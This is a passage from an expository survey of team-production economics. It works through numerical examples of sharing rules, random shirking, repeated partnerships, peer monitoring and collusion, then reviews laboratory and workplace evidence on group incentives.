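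When she works at an effort of 1, she receives 1.5 if he works and 1 if he doesn't. That averages 1.475, or 0.975 after the cost of her effort. Working harder would leave her worse off, because at an effort of 1.1 she would still receive 1.475 on average but her effort would cost 0.105 more.

Slacking is more tempting. At her most profitable lower effort, about 0.49, she would average 1.18 before any fine. She would be fined only one time in twenty at that effort, so the fine must be at least 4.13 to lower her average by the 0.206 needed to deter her. This is about twice the output the partners produce when both work. If she works at 1, she never pays the fine.

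The two partners together get 0.975 of a possible 1. They can get closer to 1 if he shirks less often, but then she is less likely to be caught if she shirks, so the fine has to be larger.

| Chance that he does nothing | Surplus | Smallest fine that deters her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 24 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 249 |

At a probability of zero the scheme fails, because no fine can deter her if she can never be the obvious culprit. The partners therefore have no best contract, since whatever positive probability they choose, a smaller one would be slightly better. Legros pointed out that they might argue about this forever unless delay made them worse off.

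It is harder to explain why Mr. 1 would shirk exactly 5 per cent of the time, since he breaks even whatever he does. Legros offered two answers. The partners could build a device that gives each of them private instructions, and he would gain nothing by disobeying it. Or the 5 per cent could describe what she believes about him. But he would also lose nothing by disobeying the device, and if she came to believe that he always worked, she would cut her own effort to about a half. The scheme also leaves her no room for error, because if she works at 0.99 on a day when he does nothing, she owes him the whole fine.

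Partners who can only work or shirk may face a worse version of this problem. In one such example, Legros found that schemes close to full efficiency require both partners to randomise. The payments again grow without limit as the loss of surplus shrinks, but they are now sometimes due even when both partners follow the plan. They won't deter a partner who cannot pay them.

### When luck affects output

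Luck makes it harder to infer effort from a single result, but it can also help distinguish one partner's shirking from another's. In a 1998 overview, *Linear Inequality Methods to Enforce Partnerships under Uncertainty*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet credit Williams and Radner (1988), in *Efficiency in Partnership When The Joint Output is Uncertain*, with first showing that this can restore full efficiency. The result depends on whether shirking by different partners changes the odds of the various outputs in different ways.

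Suppose a designer and an engineer build a machine that turns out to be worth 20, 10 or nothing. Working costs each of them 4. If both shirk, the machine is worthless. The table gives the odds in the other cases.

| | Worth 0 | Worth 10 | Worth 20 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 14 |
| Only the designer shirks | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 9 |
| Only the engineer shirks | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 7 |

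The surplus is highest, at 6, when both work, but no fixed percentage split can get both to do so. The designer's shirking lowers average output by 5, so he would need at least 80 per cent of the output to choose to work. By the same calculation the engineer would need at least 57 per cent, and the two shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

But a machine worth 10 suggests that the designer shirked, and a worthless one suggests that the engineer did. So when the machine is worth 20, the partners can give 11.25 to the designer and 8.75 to the engineer. When it is worth 10, the engineer gets all of it, and when it is worthless, the engineer pays the designer 5. If both work, the designer nets 3.75 on average and the engineer 2.25. Each would net the same by shirking, so both working is an equilibrium. The payments add up to the output in every case.

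d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call the general requirement compatibility. The designer's shirking changes the three probabilities by +0.1, +0.3 and −0.4, while the engineer's changes them by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.4. With two partners who can each work or shirk, compatibility fails only if both shifts point in exactly the same direction, meaning that one is a positive multiple of the other. With more partners or more effort levels, it fails if every partner has some deviation, possibly a random mixture of efforts, that changes the odds of each output in the same way as the others' deviations do. If compatibility holds, risk-neutral partners can support any efficient efforts that leave a surplus, whatever those efforts cost, with a balanced rule that everyone is willing to accept.

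Their proof starts from payments like Groves's, which make each partner care about the whole surplus but add up to more than the output. The partners must then collect the excess through charges that depend on output, without giving anyone a new reason to shirk. If compatibility holds, they can find charges that add up to the excess at every output, and no partner can lower their own average charge by shirking. If the charges had to cover the excess only on average, the partners could always find suitable ones, but somebody outside the partnership would have to make up the difference each time.

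Compatibility is sufficient but not necessary. Legros and Matsushima (1991), in *Efficiency in partnerships*, gave a condition that is both. As d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet present it, the test takes one possible deviation by each partner and calculates the ratio

total gain / n(1 − Σₓ minᵢ pᵢ(x))

where the total gain is what the partners would get from their separate deviations under the original division of output, and pᵢ(x) is the probability of output x when only partner i deviates. The denominator shrinks to zero as the deviations become impossible to tell apart. A balanced rule can support the first best if and only if this ratio has an upper limit. In other words, the partners fail only when their deviations are profitable in total and leave almost the same pattern of outputs. Legros and Matthews's test expresses the same idea for a partnership without luck, in which a shortfall that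 anyone could have caused must not save the partners more than it costs them.

The condition requires enough different outputs. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed that, for most partnerships with finitely many efforts and outputs, compatibility holds if the numbers of possible efforts for two of the partners add up to at most one more than the number of possible outputs. Two partners who either work or shirk therefore need at least three outputs. A project that can only succeed or fail has too few, because shirking by any partner has the same effect of making failure more likely. This is also why some partnerships stay inefficient even when the partners work together repeatedly.

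Compatibility also fails in many cases where the odds of each result depend only on the partners' total effort. If the first partner does one unit less, the odds change just as they would if the second had done one unit less. Voluntary contributions to a public project are an example, because the project depends on the total given, not on who gave it.

Random effort can help here too. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed that partners can get arbitrarily close to efficiency under weaker conditions, requiring only that some random choices of effort make their deviations distinguishable. They regard randomising as another way of introducing chance into the output. Mr. 1 randomises by occasionally staying idle, and when he is idle, an output below 1 is evidence against Ms. 2.

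### What the partners must be able to pay

The payments between the designer and the engineer are modest because their shirking affects the machine's value in quite different ways. Suppose these effects become more alike. Either one's shirking still lowers the chance of a machine worth 20 by 0.4, but the designer's now raises the chance of a machine worth 10 by 0.21 and of a worthless one by 0.19, while the engineer's raises these chances by 0.19 and 0.21. Compatibility still holds, but the designer must now receive at least 95 more when the machine is worthless than when it is worth 10.

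One way to do this is for the designer to pay the engineer 45 when the machine is worth 10, and for the engineer to pay the designer 50 when it is worthless. Ms. 2 never pays her fine if she works, but here one partner would have to pay the other 40 per cent of the time even if both worked. Risk-neutral partners would not mind, but for anyone else the risk would quickly outweigh the benefit of better incentives.

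Legros and Matsushima proved that when there is a limit on what each partner can pay, only the average limit determines whether the partnership can be efficient. In the original machine example, the two partners must be able to pay 5 between them. The engineer can provide all of it, as in the rule above. If only the designer has money, the rule must instead give the designer 6.25 when the machine is worth 20, make the designer pay 5 when it is worth 10, and leave both with nothing when it is worthless. It is again an equilibrium for both to work, but the designer now loses 1.25 on average and would refuse to join. This fits their other finding that the division of liability does matter once every partner has to be willing to take part.

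Legros concluded from his results that economists could no longer explain the capitalist firm by claiming that partnerships are less efficient. That conclusion depends on the partners having enough money. Legros and Matthews found that partners can get only as close to efficiency as their liability allows, and Shahidi concludes that a partnership should therefore include some wealthy members.

Partners without savings can still gain something from these schemes because they have pay to lose. If Mr. 1 does nothing about 29 per cent of the time, Ms. 2 will choose an effort of 1 just to avoid losing her share of the output. The surplus is then about 0.85, compared with 0.75 under equal shares. However, Mr. 1 only breaks even, and Ms. 2 would need her own money to guarantee him more.

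## 1986 to 2010: Repeated work and partners who watch one another

Many of the schemes that restore efficiency require heavy payments after a single bad result, and few partners could afford them. Partners who expect to work together for years can instead punish bad results by refusing to cooperate afterwards. Those who work side by side may also see who is shirking. From 1986 onwards, economists worked out when repeated work or mutual observation can replace fines.

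### Punishing failure over time

Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, studied two partners who repeatedly take on the same kind of project. If the partners choose efforts a₁ and a₂, the project succeeds with probability min(a₁ + a₂, 1) and otherwise fails. Neither partner sees the other's effort. A success is worth 1 to each partner, and a partner who exerts effort a reduces his own payoff by qa².

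When q = 3, a little more effort in a single project raises a partner's expected pay at a rate of 1 and his cost at a rate of 6a, so he chooses an effort of 1/6. The project then succeeds with probability 1/3, and each partner's expected payoff is 1/3 − 3/36 = 0.25. His effort also benefits his partner at a rate of 1, so in the first best 6a equals 2 and both partners exert an effort of 1/3. The probability of success rises to 2/3, and each partner's expected payoff rises to 2/3 − 1/3 ≈ 0.333.

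Suppose the partners agree to each work at 1/3 and to follow every failure with a spell of lower payoffs. At that effort, a partner who slacks slightly saves effort cost at a rate of 2 but loses current pay at a rate of only 1. To deter him, a failure must therefore reduce his future payoffs by 1. But one project in three fails even when both partners work as agreed, so the punishments take an average of 1/3 per project from each partner, which is everything he earns.

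The same calculation applies to any common effort a between 1/6 and 1/2. Each partner must lose 6a − 1 after a failure. Failure happens with probability 1 − 2a, so each partner's average payoff is (2a − 3a²) − (1 − 2a)(6a − 1) = (1 − 3a)².

| Effort of each partner | Payoff before punishments | Chance of failure | Loss needed after a failure | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.25 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.25 |
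| 1/4 | 0.313 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |

No effort in this range gives the partners more than the 0.25 they get without any agreement. Radner and colleagues proved that more complicated strategies can't raise the partners' average payoff above 0.25 if they discount the future at all, however patient they are. A shorter punishment will deter partners who are more patient, because they care more about the future, but the total payoff they lose from it has to be the same. Only partners who don't discount at all can reach the first best. They care only about their long-run average payoff, and a punishment that eventually ends doesn't lower it.

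The last row of the table suggests how partners can gain a little from repetition if effort is slightly less burdensome, with q = 2.8. If both work at 1/2, the project is certain to succeed, so a failure proves that somebody slacked. They can work that hard until the first failure and then return to their one-shot efforts for good. This gives each of them 0.30, compared with 0.268 in a single project and 0.357 in the first best. The threat deters slacking only if they value a payoff in the next project at 98.2 per cent or more of the same payoff now. Both work harder than in the first best because that is the only way to avoid being punished for bad luck.

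The loss can be much smaller when failure is rare and effort makes success much more likely. In *Optimal Sharing Rules in Repeated Partnerships*, Kobayashi, Ohta and Sekiguchi (2008) analysed partners who can only work or shirk. Suppose a successful project is worth 4, working costs 1, and the chance of success is 0.9 if both work, 0.5 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. Under equal shares, working adds only 0.8 to a partner's expected pay, so in a single project both shirk. To make up the missing 0.2, a failure must cost each partner 0.5 in future payoffs, since shirking makes failure 40 percentage points more likely. Only one project in ten fails when both work, so punishments cost each partner 0.05 on average. Together they keep 1.5 of the first-best surplus of 1.6.

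If these partners value the next project at 90 per cent of the current one, they could carry out the punishment by drawing lots after each failure, with about a 10 per cent chance of ending their cooperation permanently. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this strategy "tolerant grim trigger". Very impatient partners would do better to give one of them the whole output and let him work alone, for a surplus of 1. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that when both do work, the partner who finds effort less burdensome and contributes more should get the smaller share. He gains less from shirking, so the other partner needs the stronger incentive.

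### Moving value instead of destroying it

Repetition is more effective when only one side's effort is hidden. Radner and colleagues point out that a principal can reward an agent after a good result by taking less himself, and punish the agent after a bad one by taking more. Two partners who both need rewards after success and punishments after failure can't do this. Their combined future payoff has to fall after each failure, so they lose value even when the failure was due to bad luck.

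Partners can avoid that if their results reveal something about who shirked. Suppose the designer and the engineer from the previous section build one machine after another and split the value of each one equally. The designer would gain 1.5 by shirking, and the engineer would gain 0.5. A machine worth 10 suggests that the designer shirked, so the partners could respond by shifting future payoffs worth 5.75 from the designer to the engineer. After a worthless machine, they could shift 4.25 from the engineer to the designer, and after a machine worth 20, they could shift 0.5 in that same direction.

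These shifts take just enough from a partner who shirks to cancel the gain from shirking. Whatever one partner loses the other receives, and the shifts average zero when both work. Patient partners can spread each shift thinly over many later machines and so stay close to efficient play throughout.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved a general version. Under a folk theorem, patient enough players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold him to. Their version requires some set of actions from which no two players' deviations would produce the same odds of the various public results. The players can then get arbitrarily close to efficient payoffs. Songzi Du later noticed a mistake in the proof of one lemma, and Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin supplied a correct proof in *Erratum*.

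The 1986 partners fail this test because their projects can only succeed or fail, and a failure looks the same whoever caused it. But more detailed results may not be enough in a large group, where each person's behaviour has little effect on them. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) studied repeated games in which luck affects the signal about each player separately. Cooperation is impossible if the signals carry too little information per person compared with the rate at which players discount the future. The requirements for cooperation are far stricter if the group can only use strategies that treat its members much alike, as when everyone punishes and suffers together.

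### One partner who reports on another

A partner who can see a colleague's effort has better evidence of it than any result could provide, but he needs a reason to report it truthfully. Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, showed that if just one partner in a team of three or more sees the effort of one other, the partners can reach the first best while dividing exactly what they produce, and none of them needs savings to pay fines.

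Three partners each have the usual effort cost of a²/2, and their output is a₁ + a₂ + a₃. Each should work at 1, for a total output of 3. The first partner sees the second's effort, but nobody sees the third's. Before the output is known, the first partner reports "good" or "bad". The table shows one version of Miller's rule, with an output of 2.9 as an example of a shortfall.

| Output and report | First partner | Second partner | Third partner |
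|---|---|---|---|
| 3, "good" | 1.06 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 3, "bad" | 1.06 | 0 | 1.94 |
| 2.9, "good" | 0.058 | 2.842 | 0 |
| 2.9, "bad" | 0.06 | 0 | 2.84 |

If the second partner slacks, the first can predict the shortfall and earns slightly more by reporting it, so the second gets nothing. If the third partner slacks, the first suspects nothing and reports "good", and the third gets nothing. The first partner has no reason to slack either, because he would get only 0.06. Each row adds up to the output, so an innocent partner always receives what the guilty one loses.

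If there are only two partners and one observes the other's effort, the observer receives any penalty his colleague pays. He could therefore slack and blame his colleague. Miller found that, for this reason, two partners generally gain nothing from the observer's report.

The scheme is weaker if the partners can make secret payments. When everyone has worked, the first partner gets 1.06 whatever he reports, but the third gets 0.94 more if the report is "bad". A small bribe from the third partner would be enough to get the first to report "bad" even though the second had worked. Miller acknowledged that coalitions can defeat his rules when side payments are possible.

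### Partners who work in order

Reports are unnecessary when partners work one after another and each can see the work done before theirs, as on an assembly line. Strausz (1999), in *Efficiency in sequential partnerships*, proved that such a team has a balanced sharing rule under which efficient production is the only equilibrium outcome.

A simple rule shows how this is possible for the usual two partners, whose output is a₁ + a₂ and whose first-best efforts are both 1. The second partner receives ½ if output is at least 2 and nothing otherwise. The first partner receives the rest, which is output minus ½ in the first case and the whole output in the second. The payments always add up to output, and neither is ever negative.

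The second partner sees a₁ and knows that reaching the target would take an effort of 2 − a₁, at a cost of (2 − a₁)²/2. If a₁ is less than 1, this cost exceeds his bonus of ½, so he does nothing. The first partner then keeps the output of a₁, which leaves him less than ½ after his own cost. If the first partner works at 1, the second finishes the job, and the first nets 2 − ½ − ½ = 1 after the bonus and his own cost.

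If the first partner's effort is exactly 1, the second only breaks even by finishing the work. But the first could make him strictly willing to finish by working slightly harder, so no equilibrium gives the first partner a payoff below 1. He gets 1 only if both make the efficient effort. To share the surplus, the first partner can pay the second a fixed sum in advance. With n partners working in sequence, everyone after the first gets ½ if output reaches n, and each needs to see only how much the others have produced so far.

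This rule avoids two earlier problems. Holmström's theorem applies to partners who choose their efforts without seeing one another's, but here the second partner can see the first shirk and punish him by staying idle, so nobody has to throw money away. The threat also still works if the partners can renegotiate. If the first partner works at 0.9, he could rescue the project by raising the bonus to 0.605 to cover the second partner's higher cost of effort, but he would then net 0.99, less than he gets by working properly.

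According to Strausz, his rule is robust to renegotiation, sabotage, coalitions and noise, and it doesn't require unlimited liability. His working paper, *Moral Hazard in Sequential Teams*, adds that efficient production is possible even when partners have imperfect information about earlier actions. Teams that can arrange their work so that partners see what came before can use that information instead of the enormous fines needed when everyone works unseen.

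### What observation is worth to an employer

An employer may also gain when agents can see one another's effort, even if they never report it to him. Winter (2010), in *Transparency and incentives among peers*, analysed agents who each receive a bonus only if their joint project succeeds. He found that when efforts are complements, so that one agent's work makes another's more effective, greater transparency lowers the cost of getting everyone to work.

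*Co-location and Incentives* (Winter, 2006), the working paper behind the article, gives an example with two tasks that must both succeed. A task always succeeds if its agent works, and succeeds with probability α if he shirks. Working costs c. If neither agent sees the other, each needs a bonus of c/(1 − α) to work, provided the other works too. With α = ½ and c = 6, each bonus is 12 and the total is 24.

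If the second agent can see whether the first has worked, he still needs a bonus of 12. At that bonus, he will work if the first has worked and shirk if the first has shirked. The first agent knows that if he shirks, the second will too, putting both tasks at risk and reducing the chance of success to α², or ¼. A bonus of c/(1 − α²), or 8, is therefore enough for him. The total falls by 4 to 20, even though the employer receives no report.

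In general, the smallest bonus for agent i is

vᵢ = c/(P − Pᵢ)

where P is the chance of success if everyone works and Pᵢ is the chance if agent i shirks along with everyone who would find out, directly or through others. Since indirect observation counts, a chain in which each agent sees only the one before him is as good for the employer as any other arrangement. With three agents and the same numbers, a chain needs bonuses of 6.86, 8 and 12. The total is about 27, compared with 36 if nobody sees anybody.

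The saving depends on agents wanting to shirk when they see a colleague shirk, which they may not if their efforts are substitutes. Suppose a project succeeds for certain if both agents work, 80 per cent of the time if one does, and 30 per cent if neither does. The second agent needs a bonus of 30 to work alongside the first. But if the first shirks, the second's effort raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points instead of 20, so he has even more reason to work. The first can therefore shirk without causing the second to shirk too. Winter concluded that teams whose members handle different stages of one product benefit more from open workspaces than teams whose members all do the same job.

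### Colleagues who enforce the contract

Agents who work together repeatedly can discipline each other without acting in sequence, because each can respond next time to what the other did. Arya, Fellingham and Glover showed in *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives* that repeating a task can let an employer use weaker contracts. Che and Yoo (2001) examined in *Optimal Incentives for Teams* how an employer can best combine formal pay with the incentives that long-term colleagues give each other.

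The two salespeople from the discussion of relative pay can illustrate the saving. Each meets a target half the time by working and a quarter of the time by shirking, and working costs 1. Individual bonuses of 4 cost the employer an average of 2 per person. Suppose the employer instead pays each of them B only if both succeed, and they can see each other's effort. If one ever shirks, both shirk from then on. When they value the next period at a fraction δ of the current one, each will work if

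0.25B − 1 ≥ (1 − δ)0.125B + δ(0.0625B)

The left side is the average payoff from continued work. The right side is the average payoff from shirking alone for one period, after which both shirk. If δ is zero, B must be 8, which costs the employer 2 per person, the same as individual pay. If δ is 0.9, a bonus of about 5.5 is enough, and the average cost falls to 1.38. The employer saves almost a third because each salesperson now stands to lose the other's cooperation as well as a chance at today's bonus.

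Individual pay can't produce this saving, because one worker's shirking doesn't harm the other. But joint pay isn't always cheapest. If both salespeople face the same market, as in the earlier example, they succeed together more often, so the employer pays the joint bonus more often. Its average cost rises to 1.66, slightly above the 1.60 for a contest in which a bonus goes only to someone who succeeds alone. Kobayashi and colleagues summarise Che and Yoo's result as showing that either kind of pay can be optimal, depending on the circumstances.

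Colleagues may also punish shirking socially. In *Teams and Tournaments in Relational Contracts*, Kvaløy and Olsen (2013) distinguish Che and Yoo's mechanism, in which shirking leads others to shirk, from the one Eugene Kandel and Edward Lazear proposed in 1992, in which shirking brings a social penalty. In the usual partnership of two with equal shares, each partner chooses an effort of ½. If disapproval lowers a partner's payoff by k for each unit by which his effort falls short of 1, he chooses ½ + k instead. When k is ½, both partners choose the first-best effort of 1 and neither faces any disapproval.

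In a partnership of n, the pressure has to equal 1 − 1/n of the value of the missing effort, which is almost all of it when n is large. Partners must also be able to tell who deserves the disapproval. If expressing disapproval is unpleasant, each partner would rather leave it to the others, which is another form of the original free-rider problem. The workers in Che and Yoo's model need no extra motive to punish a shirker, because they do it by shirking themselves, which is in their own interest once cooperation has broken down.

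### Agents who collude against the employer

The same closeness can work against the employer. In the contest just described, the bonus has to be 8, and each salesperson averages 0.6 when both work. If both shirk, they avoid the effort and still succeed alone often enough to average 1.1 each. A salesperson who works while the other shirks would get 1.6 once, but salespeople who see each other's effort can punish this by going back to competing. With δ at 0.9, that threat is more than enough to keep both idle. If they can coordinate in this way, the contest loses its apparent advantage over joint pay.

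In *Decentralization and Collusion*, Baliga and Sjöström (1998) studied what the employer can do when agents can also sign secret but binding agreements with each other. An architect draws up a plan and a builder carries it out. The builder can judge the architect's effort from the plan, but nobody sees how hard the builder works. Neither has any money, so the employer cannot fine them and they can bribe each other only out of their pay.

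Suppose working costs the architect and the builder 6 each, and the project succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.3 if one does and 0.2 if neither does. If neither could see the other's effort, the employer would have to offer each a success bonus of 12, at an average total cost of 19.2. But the builder can see the architect's plan, so the employer might do better by asking the builder for a report. The builder still needs a bonus of 12, but the architect needs only 7.5 if the employer pays it only when the project succeeds and the builder confirms that the architect worked. That bonus covers the architect's cost on average, and the employer's average total cost falls to 15.6.

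This scheme fails if the builder and the architect collude. If both work, the builder nets 3.6 and the architect nothing. If both shirk and the builder gives a favourable report anyway, their combined expected pay is 3.9. The architect can promise the builder 6.5 of his bonus if the project succeeds, which leaves the builder with 3.7 on average and the architect with 0.2. Both are better off than if they had worked, but the employer's project has only a one-in-five chance of success.

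Baliga and Sjöström found that the employer does best in this example by letting the builder hire the architect instead of asking for reports. The employer pays the builder 20 for a success and the architect nothing. The builder promises the architect 7.5 of the 20 for producing a good plan, keeps 12.5, and nets 4 on average. The two would also get 4 between them by shirking, so 20 is the smallest payment that leaves them no joint reason to shirk. The average cost is 16, only 0.4 more than honest reports would cost and well below the 19.2 needed when the agents work in isolation.

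Putting the observer in charge of the pay isn't always best. If motivating the architect takes a large fee compared with what his effort adds, a builder who controls the money may prefer to save the fee and accept a poor plan. When a good plan also makes the builder easier to motivate, the employer should give the architect control of at least part of the pay. The architect then works hard because a good plan reduces the amount he must leave for the builder.

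Secrecy could restore the value of reports. If the employer pays wages secretly and sometimes pays nothing, an agent who promised a bribe can claim he was never paid, so nobody can rely on the promise. But a court would struggle to check that the employer had used the agreed odds of paying. Keeping reports secret also makes bribery difficult, though the employer could then collude with the builder to condemn the architect and avoid paying him.

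## 1997 to the present: What paid groups do in experiments and workplaces

Many firms use team incentives despite the free-rider problem. Meagher and Prasad (2012), in *Optimal Incentives in Problem Solving Teams*, cite a survey of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, in which the share using team incentives rose from 21 per cent in 1990 to 50 per cent in 2002. Economists have tested these incentives on students, whose choices an experimenter can record exactly, and on employees, who have more at stake and can watch and help one another.

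### Equal shares and group targets in the laboratory

In *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, Nalbantian and Schotter (1997) ran experiments with 408 students at New York University, most of them in anonymous groups of six. In each of 25 rounds, every student picked a number e between 0 and 100, which represented effort and cost the student e²/100 points. The experimenters later exchanged points for dollars. A computer added up the group's numbers, added a random amount between −40 and 40, and multiplied the total by 1.5 to get the group's revenue. Students saw the group's result but never one another's choices.

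One more unit of effort adds 1.5 to revenue, so the efficient effort is 75 each. A student who receives a sixth of the revenue gains only 0.25 from that unit and earns the most by choosing 12.5, whatever the others do. Under equal shares, average effort began at 34.9 and fell to 18.6 by the last round, moving toward the level the theory predicts for selfish students but not reaching it.

The group target was a version of Holmström's penalty. Students shared all the revenue if output reached 450, the efficient amount, and otherwise received 1.125 each. Everyone choosing 75 is then a Nash equilibrium, but output fell sharply once a group had missed the target enough times.

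The payoffs help explain why. Even if all six students choose 75, bad luck makes them miss the target about half the time, so each averages only about 3.5 points after the cost of effort. A student who does nothing gets 1.125 points for certain. If one member drops to 60, the chance of reaching the target falls to about 31 per cent, and anyone who stays at 75 loses about 19 points on average. Working hard therefore makes sense only for a student who is confident that all five others will work hard too. Nalbantian and Schotter also tried a target of 240 and a version without luck, but groups with targets still produced less than groups that competed.

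In the competition, two groups of six each shared their own revenue, and the group with the lower output paid a fixed sum to the other. Nalbantian and Schotter calculated that an effort of 75 is an equilibrium under this scheme too. A final scheme paid students individually. Each received 112.5 for promising an effort of 75, but only 18.75 if a random check found that they had done less.

| Scheme | Equilibrium effort | What students did |
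|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 12.5 | Average fell from 34.9 to 18.6 |
| Group target of 450 | 75 | Average ended below 50 |
| Competing groups | 75 | Average ended below 50, but above the group target |
| 70 per cent chance of a check | 75 | Median close to 75 |
| 30 per cent chance of a check | 0 | Median close to 0 after a spell of frequent checks, otherwise sometimes higher |

Checks worked when they were frequent enough that shirking earned fewer points on average than working. A student who did nothing would average 46.9 points with a 70 per cent chance of a check and 84.4 with a 30 per cent chance, compared with 56.25 for working. But only 30 students took part in this comparison, and the experimenters did not charge anyone for the checks.

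Each group worked under two schemes in turn, and low effort under the first tended to carry over into the second. After allowing for differences between the schemes, groups whose average effort had ended below 10 under equal shares began the next scheme with effort about 19 points lower than groups that had ended between 30 and 40. But students who had worked hard under another scheme shirked as much as anyone else when they moved to equal shares.

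The students had few ways to influence one another, which makes the experiment a good test of the theory but a poor guide to an office, where colleagues can talk and often notice who is working.

### Two teams that pay each other

A fixed prize gives a team little reason to work once it is sure to win or lose. Guillen, Merrett and Slonim (2013), in *A new solution for the moral hazard problem in team production*, proposed that the team with lower output pay the other an amount that grows with the difference. Suppose the usual two partners, whose output is a₁ + a₂ and whose effort costs a²/2, work alongside a second pair. Each partner receives half of his pair's output, plus half of its lead over the other pair or minus half of its shortfall.

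If all four work at 1, each receives 1. If one partner drops to 0.9, his pay falls to 0.9, so he loses 0.1 and saves only 0.095 in effort. The colleague paired with him also gets 0.9, and the other two get 1.05 each. The payments add up to 3.9, exactly what the four produced.

Each partner now has the marginal share of 1 that efficiency requires, and working at 1 is a dominant strategy. For teams of n, the payment per unit of difference has to be 1 − 1/n. Holmström's theorem does not rule this out because the partners can observe two outputs instead of one total, and each pair acts as the other's budget breaker. If one partner falls ill, the other still gains the full value of whatever he adds, whereas a fixed target may become impossible to reach.

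Guillen and colleagues tested the idea on 632 students in Sydney. Each student received 100 cents per round and could keep the money or contribute it to a group of four. Each cent contributed paid half a cent to every member, including the contributor, for a total of 2 cents. After ten rounds, the students joined new groups for another ten. In the main test of the scheme, each member of the group that contributed less lost 0.75 cents for every cent of difference between the two groups' totals, and each member of the other group gained the same amount. A contributor then got back 1.25 cents for every cent contributed, which made contributing everything a dominant strategy.

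Students under this scheme contributed an average of 80.9 cents, compared with 50.9 in a control group that repeated the original game. The control students happened to be more generous from the start, contributing 54.7 cents in the first ten rounds when the others contributed 35.1. After adjusting for this difference, the scheme raised contributions by about 50 cents.

In theory, a selfish student should contribute nothing if each cent contributed returns less than a cent to them, and everything if it returns more. Other versions of the transfer produced a result the theory did not predict.

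| Return to the contributor per cent | Predicted contribution | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 57 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 68 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 84 |
| 1.10 | 100 | 89 |
| 1.25 | 100 | 81 |
| 1.75 | 100 | 96 |

Contributions generally rose with the return, more steeply below 1 than above it, and did not jump at 1. Guillen and colleagues suggest this is because students care to different degrees about their teammates. A student who values a teammate's cent at a fraction γ of her own gains by contributing when r + 3rγ is greater than 1, where r is the return to each group member. At a return of 0.5, γ has to exceed a third, but at 0.9 it only has to exceed about 0.04.

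Rivalry also raised contributions. The transfer increased them by about 20 cents even when it left the return at 0.5, the same as in the control group. Just telling students how much another group contributed had no effect, and protecting them from losses made no clear difference.

The source of the prize money did matter. When the experimenters paid the winners' bonus and the losers lost nothing, the weaker groups gave up. In the last round they contributed 23 cents on average, while the stronger groups contributed 80 cents. Under the transfer with the same return, the weaker groups contributed 71 cents and the stronger groups 91 cents. *Adding Tournament to Tournament*, another laboratory study, also reports substantial free riding and declining effort when only teams compete. Rewards within each team kept effort up, but they require somebody to compare individuals.

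A scheme designed for partners who free-ride can fail badly if they cooperate. The Sydney experiment could not show this, because no student could contribute more than the efficient 100 cents. An extra unit of output is worth 2 to a pair, 1 from production and 1 from the other pair, so partners who decide together how hard to work will each work at 2 instead of 1. If both pairs do this, the transfers cancel out, and each pair spends 4 on effort to produce an output of 4.

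### Group pay at work

A rise in output after a firm introduces a group bonus is consistent with the free-rider argument, because someone who receives a seventh of a bonus has more reason to work than someone on a flat wage. The theory predicts that output will rise less than it would if employees worked at the efficient level of effort. This is harder to check because nobody knows how much they would produce at that level.

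The best evidence on what a bonus achieves comes from a German bakery chain with 193 shops and 1,300 employees. The chain was under pressure from the discount supermarkets Aldi and Lidl, which had begun selling cheap fresh bread. From April to June 2014, it offered a bonus for beating sales targets to staff in half its shops, which the researchers picked at random. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2017), in *Team Incentives and Performance*, found that the bonus raised sales and customer numbers by 3 per cent each and wages by 2.2 per cent. Each dollar of bonus generated $3.80 in sales and $2.10 in profit.

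According to the 2015 working paper, the staff did not know they were in an experiment, and staff turnover and job satisfaction did not worsen. Many shops sold more than the amount at which the bonus stopped growing, so a higher cap might have achieved more. The chain then extended the bonus to every shop, and the original control shops caught up over the next six months. The randomised comparison covered only one company and lasted only three months.

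According to the free-rider argument, output should fall when a firm replaces individual pay with group pay, because each worker then keeps only part of what he adds. Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, studied a garment plant that moved from individual to group piece rates over three years. Productivity rose by an average of 14 per cent. The earliest teams improved most, and the gain shrank as more workers joined. Nobody assigned workers to teams at random, so some of the gain may reflect who joined first. The plant also changed how people worked, and the 14 per cent includes the effects of both that change and the change in pay.

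In February 1995 Continental Airlines promised all 35,000 of its hourly employees a monthly bonus if the whole company met a performance goal. One baggage handler can hardly affect such a goal in a company that large, so a selfish one should ignore the bonus. Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, nevertheless concluded that the bonus raised performance. According to an earlier version of the study (2000), they compared airports where workers could earn the bonus with airports where they could not. This removes the effect of anything that changed at both kinds of airport, but the estimate would still include the effect of any other improvement that occurred only where workers could earn the bonus.

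Few researchers have tried to measure how much profit firms still lose under a working bonus scheme. *Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* used the payroll records of a copper mine that paid its teams a production bonus. The researchers estimated a model of the miners' choices and compared the mine's profits with what it could have earned if its managers had known everything the workers knew. About two-thirds of the gap came from free riding and the other costs of motivating workers whose effort is hidden. The rest came from the simple form of the bonus, which the researchers attributed to the cost of writing and running a more complicated contract.

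Better contract design alone would have closed only a third of the gap at the mine, which gives some support to Holmström's concern. But this estimate depends on the theory being correct. If miners also worked hard out of loyalty to their crew, the model would need a different explanation for their effort, and the split between the two causes could change.

### Why people free-ride less than the theory predicts

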